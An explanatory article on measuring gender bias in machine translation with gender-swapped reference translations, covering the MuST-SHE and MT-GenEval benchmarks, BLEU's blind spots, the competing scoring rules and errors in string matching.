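# Gender swaps as a measure of gender bias in machine translation

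## Why translation has to choose a gender

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic skew in the gender that translation software gives to the people in a text. It usually favours the masculine, so when a woman says in English where she was born, the Italian translation may use masculine forms for her. Researchers described the problem as early as 2004. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers from 2016 to 2024 on how automatic translation handles people's gender. They found a consensus that the problem has persisted through two changes of technology, and that large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, still default to masculine forms.

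One way to measure the skew is to compare the machine's output with two human translations of each test sentence. The correct reference has the right gender for every person, and the swapped reference is the same translation with its gender-marked words put into the opposite gender. A program counts how often the output contains the correct form of each of those words and how often it contains the opposite form, which is a gender swap. When most swaps are from feminine to masculine, researchers read them as a sign of a masculine default, a tendency to produce masculine forms whoever the sentence describes. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method together with MuST-SHE, a collection of short segments from TED talks with their recordings and translations.

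### Gender and agreement

The MuST-SHE sentence "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" in Italian if the speaker is a woman and "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai" if the speaker is a man. Standard Italian has no gender-neutral ending for these verbs, so a translator who uses them has to choose one of the two. In French, "a good teacher" is either "une bonne enseignante" or "un bon enseignant", and the choice changes all three words. In Spanish, "she is a good friend" is "ella es una buena amiga" and "he is a good friend" is "él es un buen amigo". Turkish uses "o iyi bir arkadaş" for both.

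Linguists call Italian, French and Spanish grammatical gender languages. Every noun in them is either masculine or feminine (some other languages add a neuter), and the words that go with the noun change form to match it, which is called agreement. The gender of a noun for a thing is arbitrary. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. The gender of a noun for a person normally matches the person's gender, so studies of gender bias cover only words about people. English marks gender only in its pronouns, in pairs such as "mom" and "dad", and in a few nouns such as "actress".

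Gender agreement affects much more than nouns. For *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022), six annotators with training in linguistics or translation labeled every gender-marked word in the MuST-SHE references by word type.

| Word type | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 487 | 325 | 413 |
| Pronouns | 104 | 61 | 48 |
| Limiting adjectives ("my", "some", "this") | 118 | 106 | 149 |
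| Descriptive adjectives ("glad", "exhausted") | 676 | 576 | 448 |
| Nouns | 607 | 344 | 346 |
| Verbs | 107 | 494 | 622 |
| Total | 2,099 | 1,906 | 2,026 |

Most tests of gender bias concentrate on nouns, which make up only about a fifth of the words. The gap in the verb row is large because the languages form their past tenses differently. Italian and French often use "to be" as the auxiliary, and the participle then agrees with the subject, so "she left" is "è partita" in Italian and "he left" is "è partito". Spanish uses "se ha ido" for both.

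Whether a sentence shows gender can therefore depend on the translator's wording. The French reference for the Mumbai sentence has "née" (born, feminine), but it renders "brought up" as "j'ai grandi", which a man could also say. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in English and Italian texts, gives Italian examples. The plural "sensibili" (sensitive) has one form for both genders. So does "insegnante" (teacher), but an adjective beside it can show the gender: "vecchia insegnante" is an old woman who teaches, and "vecchio insegnante" is an old man who does. Words within a phrase also have to agree in gender. "Una strana amica" means a strange friend who is a woman, and mixing genders in that phrase would be as ungrammatical as "a dogs" is in English.

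### Where the information comes from

To choose a gendered ending, a translator needs to know the person's gender, and the evidence for it varies from sentence to sentence.

Sometimes the source sentence determines the gender. In an Italian translation of "My mum was born in Mumbai", "born" has to be the feminine "nata", and "nato" is a mistake whatever anyone thinks about bias. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such mistakes in Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper referred to as "he" in English became "la governante", a woman, and a farmer referred to as "she" became "il contadino", a man. Both errors follow the stereotype for the job.

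Names are borderline evidence of gender. MuST-SHE counts a name such as Paul as a cue. The guidelines of Rescigno and colleagues count names only for well-known public figures whose gender is on record, because naming customs differ between cultures and a person's name may not match their pronouns.

In other sentences, the words don't indicate gender, and the answer has to come from elsewhere. Someone who reads "I was born in Mumbai" can't tell the speaker's gender, but someone who hears a recording may infer it from the voice, and someone who knows the speaker already knows it. Speech translation is an interesting test because a direct system, which translates from the audio itself, has access to the voice, whereas a cascade system transcribes the speech first and translates only the text. Voice is an imperfect guide, though, and Savoldi and colleagues warn in a 2025 review that linking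 gender to pitch can push people into a crude two-way classification.

Sometimes the text gives no way to know a person's gender. "The professor helped the kid", standing alone, could have a "profesor" or a "profesora" in Spanish, and a "niño" or a "niña". Human translators face the same difficulty. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) cite the cook in Daphne du Maurier's *Rebecca*, whose gender the novel never states. Translators into five languages with grammatical gender still had to make the cook a man or a woman.

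When an English sentence leaves a person's gender open, a masculine translation is not an error, but a heavy masculine tilt across many such sentences is still informative. Rescigno and colleagues measured this tilt in Italian translations of English sentences drawn from the MuST-SHE material, where 909 of their 1,559 gender tags for people were ambiguous. When TowerLLM, a language model tuned for translation, gave one of these ambiguous people a visible gender, the form was masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times. For mBART, an older translation model, the counts were 221 and 29.

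Those 909 tags also show that the line between the last two situations depends on what information the translator has. The guidelines tag the "I" of a sentence on its own as ambiguous, but in MuST-SHE the same "I" can have a definite gender because the benchmark includes the recording. Comparing correct and swapped references requires a definite gender, since otherwise neither translation can be called the correct one.

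### What BLEU measures

A reference translation is a human translation of a test sentence, with which a program compares the machine's output. For two decades the standard comparison has been BLEU, a score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002. BLEU rests on overlap. The program takes the single words of the output, then its runs of two, three and four words, and works out what share of each also occurs in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ for these four shares, the score is

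BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. The program pools the counts over the whole test set, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and a system writes "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". Four of the six words match, and one of the five pairs of adjacent words. If another system writes "Sono nata e cresciuta a Bombay", five words and four pairs match. The first output changes the speaker from a woman to a man, while the second uses an older name for the same city. BLEU lowers the score for both, and the kind of mismatch can't be identified from the final score.

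Gendered words also make up only a small share of a whole test set. Bentivogli and colleagues put the gender-marked words in MuST-SHE at about 2,000 out of some 30,000, even though they had picked only segments that contain at least one such word. An ordinary test set doesn't guarantee that. The other words determine most of the score, so a system can translate gender much more accurately with little visible change in BLEU, or gain BLEU for reasons unrelated to gender.

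Ordinary test sets have another defect, which Savoldi and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 survey. If the references contain the same surplus of men as the training data, a system that defaults to the masculine will match them most of the time, so the bias that a researcher wanted to detect will raise its score.

### Measures before 2020

Early evidence came from people reading translations. In 2014 Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science, ran an interview with herself through a commercial translation system and found that it repeatedly called her "he", although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman. When she raised this at a workshop with Google and several language-processing experts, they said after about twenty minutes that they could fix it.

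Researchers have measured gender bias with template sentences, mostly about occupations. Prates and colleagues took about 1,000 job titles from US labour statistics, put them into sentences such as the Hungarian "ő egy mérnök" ("he or she is an engineer") in twelve languages with genderless pronouns, and translated them into English. A system without a preference should write "he" and "she" about equally often. The translations strongly favoured "he", more than the share of men in those jobs would explain. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà translated 1,000 sentences from English into Spanish, using the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a…", and checked whether "friend" became "amiga". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a larger set of occupation sentences with pronoun cues, for eight target languages.

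Templates give clean comparisons because only the gender cue changes, but the sentences lack variety. They test little besides job titles, they seldom resemble how people talk, and a developer can tune a system to a few fixed patterns without improving it elsewhere.

Other groups used natural text and relied on BLEU. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, used speeches from the European Parliament, where men spoke about two thirds of the sentences. They put a "MALE" or "FEMALE" tag in front of each English sentence, trained one system with tags and one without for each of ten target languages, and compared the scores. With tags, the score for French rose from 37.82 to 39.26 and the score for Italian from 31.46 to 31.75. Spanish adjectives agree with the speaker's gender, as French ones do, but the Spanish score fell from 42.47 to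 42.28. Danish, which has no such agreement, gained 0.31.

BLEU rises in Danish and stalls in Spanish, so it does not track gender agreement very closely. Vanmassenhove and colleagues report that agreement gains are very hard to see in BLEU, and that in many of the French sentences the tagged system scored higher because it had picked a different, equally correct word. In the outputs, they found "heureux" corrected to "heureuse" for a woman who says she is happy, but both systems used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

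Two other experiments point the same way. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, adapted an English–Arabic system on 900,000 sentences with gender labels. In their first attempt BLEU rose by two points on the sentences where gender matters and fell by 0.38 overall, so anyone who saw only the overall figure would have called the change a step back. (A gentler training setting then improved both figures.)

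In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) changed the input to a translation system without changing the system itself. They used Google Translate to translate a 1,244-sentence monologue by the comedian Sarah Silverman into Hebrew, where verbs show the speaker's gender. Most of the output had her speaking as a man. They then put "She said to them:" before each sentence and removed the translated prefix afterwards, which raised the BLEU score from 18.67 to 20.97. The wrong-gender prefix "He said:" also raised it, to 19.2, perhaps because the word "said" pushed the system towards spoken language. Some of the gain from "She said to them:" presumably has the same source, but the BLEU scores don't show how much. Moryossef and colleagues therefore used a grammatical parser to count masculine and feminine verbs in the Hebrew, and found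 that the share of feminine forms rose close to that in the human translation.

### Swapping to measure and swapping to train

Gender swapping is older than MuST-SHE. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a test that gives a system "He went to the park", then "She went to the park", and compares how well it does on each. The paper adds that an average over all sentences can hide the bias. If a system links women to "secretary" correctly 60% of the time and men 20% of the time, and the reverse is true for "doctor", the averages for men and women are equal.

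Bentivogli and colleagues slightly understate earlier work when they write that it had swapped only pronouns. Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, a study of software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, also changed "Mr." to "Mrs." and "mother" to "father", and the word list of Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, included "actor" and "actress", "king" and "queen". Both studies were of English, where a list of word pairs covers nearly all the changes needed. The new work in 2020 also swapped articles, adjectives and participles in the translation with which the program compares the output.

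Both of those 2018 studies also swapped words to reduce bias in a system by changing the data it learns from. In the corpus that Zhao and colleagues used, more than 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun were male. They made a second copy with all the genders reversed and trained on both. In the standard example, repeated in *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the man cleaned the kitchen" is added alongside "the woman cleaned the kitchen", so the training data no longer links cleaning mostly with women. Careless swapping produces nonsense such as "he gave birth" or "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues added a rule that blocks a swap when the word refers to a named person.

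A swapped reference is deliberately incorrect and is used only for scoring, so the translation system never sees it. One Italian reference in MuST-SHE describes a woman's friends as "queste signore anziane" ("these older ladies"). The swapped version, "questi signore anziani", makes "these" and "older" masculine but leaves the noun feminine, because the English "women" had already fixed the noun's gender. The phrase would teach a system bad Italian if it were used for training, but it works for scoring because the scoring program needs only the masculine form of each word that should be feminine.

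## How a translated word is counted as correct, swapped or neither

Each test segment comes with a short list of word pairs, each containing the correct form and its opposite in gender. The pairs for the Mumbai sentence are "nata"/"nato" and "cresciuta"/"cresciuto". The scoring program records a correct match if the system's output contains the first form, a gender swap if it contains the second, and an unmatched word if it contains neither. Researchers have treated unmatched words in different ways when combining the three counts for a test set into one score, and two systems can change places in a ranking when the rule changes.

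### Building MuST-SHE

Bentivogli and colleagues took their segments from MuST-C, a large collection of transcribed and translated TED talks. They searched for suitable segments and then chose among them by hand. A random sample would have made a poor test because many sentences in a talk contain no information about anyone's gender and most of the speakers are men. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) counted 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women.

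They first read 2,500 randomly drawn sentence pairs to see how gender agreement shows up in talks. From these they wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text of a given form. A pattern might match "I was" in the English and a feminine participle after "sono" in the Italian. They widened the search with lists of 50 French and 50 Italian adjectives that describe people, and more than 1,000 English job titles from US labour statistics.

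Searches like these also return sentences that fit a pattern by accident. The researchers removed these by hand and kept every English sentence that had turned up with both an Italian and a French translation. They chose the rest to roughly balance feminine and masculine forms, female and male speakers, and the two kinds of evidence for gender. They also checked the recordings and corrected those that were misaligned with the text. The first release had 1,062 English–Italian and 1,074 English–French segments from 273 speakers, with 696 segments appearing in both sets.

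| Where the evidence for gender is | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine | French, feminine | French, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the audio (speakers talk about themselves) | 278 | 282 | 316 | 296 |
| In the words ("she", "mom", "Paul") | 238 | 264 | 226 | 236 |

Because of this balance, a system that always writes the masculine gets only about half of its matched words right. In about half of the segments in the second row, the speaker and the person described have different genders, so a system that copied the gender of the voice would fail there too. However, a kind of agreement for which nobody wrote a search pattern could enter the benchmark only by luck.

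Later releases of MuST-SHE are slightly larger. FBK, the research institute in Trento that maintains it, lists 1,095 Italian, 1,108 French and 1,164 Spanish segments in the current one. *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) added a German speech set of 200 segments with 349 annotated words.

### Writing the swapped references

After the segments were chosen, a linguist marked the words to score. A word qualifies if its form shows the person's gender and the English word it translates does not. In the segment about Dean Kamen, "one of the great DIY innovators", the Italian reference has "uno dei più grandi innovatori" and the swapped one has "una delle più grandi innovatrici". "Grandi" is the same in both because it has one form for both genders. "La sua tecnologia" ("his technology") is also the same in both, because "la" and "sua" agree with "tecnologia" and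 not with Kamen.

The same restriction produced the ungrammatical "questi signore anziani", and it has a small effect on scoring. If a system turned these older women into men in fluent Italian and wrote "questi signori anziani", the program would count two swaps, for "questi" and "anziani". It would not count "signori", the most obvious mistake of the three, because the noun is not on its list.

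A second linguist repeated the work independently. The two never disagreed about the kind of evidence for gender in segments where the audio carries it. Bentivogli and colleagues put disagreement on the other segments at around 0.03%, but that would be less than one segment out of some 960, so they probably mean 3%. They dropped those cases. The two versions of the swapped references differed in around 11% of cases, and the researchers traced every difference to an oversight and corrected it. That is a high error rate for a mechanical task, and it suggests that a second person should check swapped references written by a single annotator. A word that the annotator overlooks has no opposite form, so it drops out of the score without anyone noticing.

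### Matching one sentence

The segment with the older women starts "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends". The Italian reference has six annotated words, and the program pairs each with its form in the other gender: "delle"/"dei", "sue"/"suoi", "care"/"cari", "amiche"/"amici", "queste"/"questi" and "anziane"/"anziani". Suppose a system writes "Si incontrava con due dei suoi più cari amici, queste donne più vecchie".

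The program splits this output into words and checks each pair. It finds the swapped forms "dei", "suoi", "cari" and "amici" and records four swaps. It finds "queste" and records a correct match. For the last pair, it finds neither "anziane" nor "anziani" because the system used "vecchie", another word for "old", so it records an unmatched word. "Vecchie" is feminine and correct, but the program can only look for the two forms on its list.

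The four swaps in this sentence come from one decision. Once the system had made the friends masculine, Italian grammar required "dei", "suoi" and "cari" to be masculine too. Systems nearly always respect this agreement. When Savoldi and colleagues checked whole phrases in 2022, they found only one or two mixed-gender phrases in most of their automatic comparisons. So two thousand annotated words represent far fewer than two thousand separate choices of gender, and a difference of a few points between two systems is less certain than the word count suggests.

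Bentivogli and colleagues allow at most one match for each annotated word, so a system can't gain by repeating a word. If an output contains "nata" three times, it earns one correct match. This limit doesn't settle whether one output word can match two annotated words. For example, the Spanish reference for "the first Muslim homecoming queen, the first Somali student senator" contains "la primera" twice. If a system combines the two titles and writes "la primera" only once, a program that uses each output word once would record two matches and two unmatched words, while a program that reuses output words would record four matches. Anyone who rewrites the scoring program has to choose between these methods, and the choice can change the coverage for the same output.

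### The scoring rules

Let N be the number of annotated words in the test set, C the number of correct matches, W the number of gender swaps and U the number of unmatched words, so that N = C + W + U.

Bentivogli and colleagues scored each output twice in 2020, once against the correct references and once against the swapped ones, and took the difference:

accuracy on the correct references = C / N

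accuracy on the swapped references = W / N

difference = (C − W) / N

They did the same with BLEU, but gendered words make up too little of the text to change the score much. For Italian, the direct and cascade systems both had a BLEU difference of 1.8 points, while their word-level differences were 26.9 and 23.6 points respectively.

Gaido and colleagues, a group with nearly the same members, changed the rule later that year. Their example is a woman who says "I have been". The correct reference has "sono stata" and the swapped one "sono stato". A system that writes "stato" has the gender wrong. A system that writes "andata" has the right gender and a different verb. Both lose the point for a correct match, and the earlier scores don't cleanly separate the two kinds of failure. Gaido and colleagues therefore split the score into two steps:

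term coverage = (C + W) / N

gender accuracy = C / (C + W)

Term coverage is the share of annotated words whose gender the program can check. Gender accuracy is the share of those words that have the right gender, and the swap rate is the rest, W / (C + W), where C is the number of correct words and W is the number of swapped words. Researchers usually calculate gender accuracy separately for words that should be feminine and words that should be masculine.

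Changing the measure can change the result of a comparison. In the 2020 results for French, the direct system scored 46.0% on the correct references and 19.0% on the swapped ones, a difference of 27.0 points. The cascade scored 49.6% and 20.5%, a difference of 29.1 points. Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the direct system was worse at gender in French. If no annotated word was counted as both correct and swapped, the same figures give both systems a gender accuracy of 70.8%, which means the cascade produced more of the expected words but was no better at choosing their gender.

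Gender accuracy has a weakness of its own, since a system can get a high score from a handful of matched words. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, who were testing translation into new gender-neutral Italian endings, multiplied the two steps together again:

coverage-weighted accuracy = C / (C + W) × (C + W) / N = C / N

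They wanted a figure that is fair to systems with different coverage. With only two genders in play, the formula brings back the accuracy on the correct references from 2020. (Their own benchmark has three forms for each word, and only the neutral one counts as correct.)

### The rule in MT-GenEval

The other widely used design scores whole segments. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) is a test built from Wikipedia sentences for eight target languages, among them Arabic, Hindi and Russian. In one part of it, only a sentence before the one to translate shows the person's gender. For example, "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970" follows a sentence that calls her "she". Professional translators wrote a correct Italian reference with "la brigadiera" and a swapped one with "il brigadiere". The scoring program needs no further annotation. It finds the words that occur in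 the swapped reference but not in the correct one, here "il" and "brigadiere". The segment fails if the output contains any of these words and passes otherwise.

The rule does not penalize unmatched words. An output that calls Hasanova "la responsabile", a feminine phrase meaning "the person in charge", passes, as it should. An output that omits her job also passes, as would an empty one. The rule detects only visible swaps, so other measures are needed to detect bad translation. A single swapped word fails the whole segment, however many other words are right, so long segments with many gendered words have more chances to fail.

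In the other part of MT-GenEval, the sentence itself shows the gender, and annotators wrote a second English version with the gender reversed. For example, "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" is paired with a version that uses "his" and "he". The program counts a pair as correct only if both translations pass. A system that always writes the masculine would pass the masculine half and fail the feminine half, so it would score zero under this rule, compared with 50% if each segment counted separately.

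Currey and colleagues also measure quality on these pairs by subtracting the BLEU score on the feminine versions from the BLEU score on the masculine versions. This can detect errors that a list of gendered words would miss. One of their German systems translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", which is nearly right, but translated the same sentence about a mother as "I took care of my mother". Both translations had the correct gender. The BLEU gap mixes errors of this kind with gender errors, so it complements the pass rate but can't replace it.

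### Two systems under four rules

Two hypothetical systems each translate ten segments, with one annotated word per segment. System X produces 4 correct matches, 2 gender swaps and 4 unmatched words, so its term coverage is 60%. System Y produces 5 correct matches, 3 swaps and 2 unmatched words, so its term coverage is 80%. When each segment has one annotated word and there are no stray matches, MT-GenEval's rule passes every segment except those with a swap. A system's score is then (C + U) / N, where C is the number of correct matches, U the number of unmatched words and N the number of segments.

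| Rule | Formula | System X | System Y | How the rule treats unmatched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the correct references, or coverage-weighted accuracy | C / N | 40% | 50% | All wrong |
| Difference between the two references | (C − W) / N | 20 points | 20 points | Half right |
| Gender accuracy | C / (C + W) | 67% | 62.5% | Left out |
| MT-GenEval's pass rate | (C + U) / N | 80% | 70% | All right |

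Y wins under the first rule, X and Y tie under the second, and X wins under the last two. The outputs are the same each time, and the rules differ only in how they treat unmatched words.

The "half right" in the second row follows from W = N − C − U, which gives C − W = 2 × (C + U/2) − N. The difference C − W therefore rises and falls with C + U/2, the correct matches plus half of the unmatched words. This sum is 4 + 2 = 6 for X and 5 + 1 = 6 for Y. Gender accuracy leaves out the unmatched words, so reading it as a result for the whole test assumes that they are right as often as the matched ones. That would give X about 6.7 correct words out of ten and Y about 6.3.

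The true share of segments with the right gender lies between the first and last rows. X has the right gender in at least 4 and at most 8 segments, and Y in at least 5 and at most 7. The counts aren't enough to tell which did better, so someone has to read X's four unmatched words to find out. Some of those words may have no gender, as linguists found when they read real outputs, and so be neither right nor wrong. The gap between the bounds equals the share of unmatched words. A gender accuracy of 67% is therefore much less informative at 60% coverage than at 95%, and readers can't tell how uncertain the figure is if a paper leaves out coverage. The two percentages in the 2020 paper are enough to recover C, W and U, so a reader can apply any of the four rules to them.

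Coverage also varies by type of word. Savoldi and colleagues found in 2022 that systems produced between 74% and 81% of the annotated function words, such as articles and pronouns, but only 44% to 59% of the nouns, verbs and descriptive adjectives. A phrase like "brought up" can be translated in many more ways than "the", so a system is less likely to produce the annotated word. In Spanish, function words are about a third of the annotations, but at the midpoints of those ranges they make up roughly 43% of the words that enter gender accuracy. The score therefore gives extra weight to function words, which are also the words a program most easily finds in the wrong place.

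### Where string matching goes wrong

The program compares strings of letters without any analysis of the grammar, so its counts can be wrong before any formula applies.

A program can easily avoid some errors by comparing whole words and splitting the text in the right places. French usually makes a feminine form by adding an ending to the masculine one, so a program that searched for letters anywhere in the text would find the masculine "né" inside the feminine "née". *How to Split* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues) compared about 2,000 pairs of forms from MuST-SHE in both French and Italian, and found the feminine form longer in almost 95% of the French pairs, against 15% of the Italian ones. The French reference for Dean Kamen has "l'un des grands innovateurs", where the annotated word is "un". A program that splits only at spaces would treat "l'un" as one word and miss it.

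Articles are harder to score because they are common and belong to all kinds of nouns. One German segment in the 2024 set comes from a woman who says that the other hat she has worn in her work is as an activist. The annotated pairs are "der"/"den" and "Aktivistin"/"Aktivist". The reference also contains "den ich bei meiner Arbeit getragen habe" ("that I have worn in my work"), in which "den" refers to the hat. A system that reproduced this reference exactly would therefore output both the correct and the swapped form of the article. Gaido and colleagues define gender accuracy over the words that the system generates in one form or the other, but the definition doesn't specify how to count a word when both forms appear. A program that looks for the correct form first would score the sentence as fully correct, while one that looks for the swapped form first would count a swap in a perfect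 translation.

Errors can also raise a system's score. Suppose the output turns a female activist into a man and ends "ist der eines Aktivisten" ("is that of an activist"). A program that checks for the correct form first will find "der" and record a correct match. The noun should count as a swap, but German adds an ending here, so "Aktivisten" doesn't match the listed "Aktivist" and the program records it as unmatched. The sentence therefore gets a gender accuracy of 100%. MT-GenEval's rule would also pass it, because "den" occurs in both references and drops out, leaving only "Aktivist", which doesn't match "Aktivisten".

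MT-GenEval's subtraction keeps the perfect translation in this example from failing, but a translation with the right gender can still fail if it uses one of the leftover words for an unrelated reason. In the Hasanova segment, the leftover words are "il" and "brigadiere", and the correct reference has "nel 1970" for "in 1970". If a system wrote "la brigadiera capo durante il 1970" ("during 1970"), it would have her gender right, but the segment would fail because of the "il" before the year. Piergentili and colleagues also scan the output word by word for forms such as "il" and "la", so their count can go wrong in the same way.

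Nobody has published a count of these stray matches, but the 2022 results of Savoldi and colleagues strongly hint that they are common among articles. An article agrees with its noun, and the systems in that study almost never broke agreement, so gender accuracy should be similar for articles and nouns. But for the two smaller systems, in all three languages, accuracy on masculine words was 89–95% for nouns and 68–77% for articles, and accuracy on feminine words was 16–37% for nouns and 47–54% for articles. Accuracy for articles is much closer to 50% in both cases, as it would be if many of the matched articles belonged to other nouns, whose gender has nothing to do with the person.

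Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Articles have higher coverage, so the program scores many of them in phrases whose noun it couldn't match, and those nouns may be easier or harder ones. Some articles also stand before nouns with a single form for both genders. Savoldi and colleagues say that counting single words can't show how far a noun constrains its article. But to produce the whole gap, the unmatched nouns would have to behave very differently from the matched ones, and in opposite directions for the two genders.

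A stricter way of matching removes most of the risk. In the same study, Savoldi and colleagues also marked agreement chains, which are groups of words that must share a gender, such as "la primera reina musulmana" ("the first Muslim queen"). Their modified program accepts a chain only if the output contains all of its words, so an "il" that belongs to a year can't complete a chain by itself. The program then records whether the whole chain has the right gender, the whole chain has the wrong gender, or the chain mixes the two. For their smaller Spanish system that splits text into word pieces, 95.5% of the masculine chains had the right gender. This is close to the 89% for its masculine nouns and far from the 70% for its masculine articles, which fits the suspicion about stray matches. However, only 30–50% of the chains were accepted, because a system has to reproduce every word of a phrase.

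Another check is to compare the program's verdicts with people's. Currey and colleagues had three commercial systems translate 600 segments into each of the eight languages and asked two professional translators whether the gender was right. They measured agreement with an F-score, which combines the share of the program's positive verdicts that are right with the share of the translators' positive verdicts that it finds. The score is 1 when the program and the translators agree completely, and it ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. They had also tried a rule based on which of the two references is more probable under a model, but dropped it because it agreed less well with people.

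These figures look better than they are, because a program can get a fair F-score by passing every output. The Spanish judge accepted the gender in about 58% of outputs. If the F-score refers to accepted segments, passing everything would score 0.73, so the rule's 0.89 is a real improvement. In Hindi, where the judge accepted about 61%, passing everything would score 0.76, and the rule's 0.80 is hardly better. The two Hindi judges also agreed less than the judges for any other language, so they may be responsible for some of the shortfall. There is no such check for segments in reversed pairs, because the judges disagreed so much on them that Currey and colleagues set their verdicts aside.

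## When a high swap rate shows bias and when it shows only error

The two references for a test sentence differ only in gender, so if an output matches the swapped reference better than the correct one, its vocabulary and word order can't be the reason. Bentivogli and colleagues base their argument on this, and write that higher scores on the swapped references "can signal a potentially gender-biased behaviour". A significantly higher score against the swapped references points to a bias towards the masculine if the segments need feminine forms, and towards the feminine if they need masculine forms.

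With gender accuracy, C / (C + W), the same test is whether a system scores below 50%, which happens exactly when swaps (W) outnumber correct matches (C). Gaido and colleagues take such a score as a sign of "a particularly strong bias". A system with a weaker bias can still score above 50%, and Bentivogli and colleagues had already inferred bias from a weaker sign. In their BLEU results, every system matched the correct references better than the swapped ones, even on feminine segments. They inferred a masculine bias in all but one system because this advantage was smaller on feminine segments than on masculine ones.

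A swap is a mistake, and a poor system can make many mistakes without being biased. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues adopt an older definition from research on computer systems in general, under which a translation model is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Counting swaps separately for each gender can show whether the mistakes are systematic, but the researcher needs a further argument to show whether they are unfair, and to whom.

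### Splitting the swaps by gender

Suppose a test has 100 feminine and 100 masculine words, and four systems produce every word in either the feminine or the masculine form, so term coverage is complete. The first system always uses the masculine form, and the second chooses between the two at random with equal probability. The third gets 90% of the words right in each group. The fourth gets every masculine word right but only 60% of the feminine ones.

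| System | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | Overall swap rate | Gap | Masculine share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100 points | 100% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 points | 50% |
| Leans masculine | 60% | 100% | 20% | 40 points | 70% |

The always-masculine system and the coin flipper have the same overall swap rate, but the first turns every woman into a man, while the second makes about 50 swaps in each direction. You can tell them apart only by counting swaps separately for each gender. Real systems can come close to the always-masculine system. Gaido and colleagues tested text translation systems on words speakers used about themselves, and found an overall accuracy of 51–52%, with about 16% on feminine words and 88–90% on masculine ones.

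All 40 of the leaning system's swaps go from feminine to masculine, but the 50% line can't be used to detect this bias because the system gets more than 50% right for both genders. A system could also fall below the line without any lean by getting 40% right for both genders, though that would be strange, since reversing every choice would make it more accurate.

The last two columns come from the accuracies on masculine words (Aₘ) and on feminine words (A_f):

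gap = Aₘ − A_f

masculine share = (Aₘ + 1 − A_f) / 2

The second formula gives the masculine share by adding the masculine words that the system left masculine to the feminine words that it turned masculine, then dividing by the total. This share equals 50% plus half the gap, so either figure can be calculated from the other. The gap more clearly shows the difference in how well a system serves the two groups, while the share more clearly shows how often each gender appears in the translated text.

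Chance also produces gaps. If each word were an independent coin flip, a group of 100 words would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests, and the gap between two such groups would be within 14 points of zero about as often. Words in the same phrase agree in gender, so results from a real test with 100 words in each group vary more than this. Stray matches pull both accuracies towards 50%, which makes a biased system's gap look smaller.

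The formula for the masculine share assumes equal numbers of feminine and masculine words. Suppose that 140 of the 200 words were masculine. The system that is right 90% of the time would then make 14 swaps from masculine to feminine and 6 from feminine to masculine, so the raw counts alone might suggest a bias towards the feminine. Precision, the share of the forms a system writes that are right, would wrongly suggest a bias towards the masculine, because 54 of the 68 feminine forms would be right (79%), compared with 126 of the 132 masculine forms (95%). The accuracy within each group would still be 90%.

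Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found this effect in a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. They tested the same trained model on the original biographies and on two versions with as many women as men in every occupation. They correlated the gap between the genders in each occupation with the proportion of women in that occupation's training data. When they measured the gap by the share of people the model classified correctly, the correlation hardly changed (0.78 against 0.75). When they measured it by precision, the correlation was 0.71 on the original data and −0.80 and −0.89 on the balanced versions, so the same model seemed to have the opposite bias.

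### How a 70/30 imbalance becomes a masculine default

Men gave 68% of the TED talks in MuST-C and spoke 71% of its English–Italian segments, so their share is roughly 70% by either measure. A model trained only on these talks and given only the text "I was born in Mumbai" would assign a probability of roughly 70% to the masculine "nato" and 30% to the feminine "nata". These probabilities would accurately estimate how often men and women say such things in the talks.

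The system then has to write one of the two. Translation systems normally look for the most likely output, so this one writes "nato". Over 100 such sentences, it writes 100 masculine forms where the training data had 70. If it instead drew at random according to the probabilities, it would write about 70 and pass the imbalance on without enlarging it.

However, drawing the gender at random makes a system less accurate. On new sentences with the same 70/30 mix, the always-masculine system is right 70% of the time, and the random one is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Tuning a system for accuracy on ordinary text therefore favours the masculine default, even if the developers have no view about gender.

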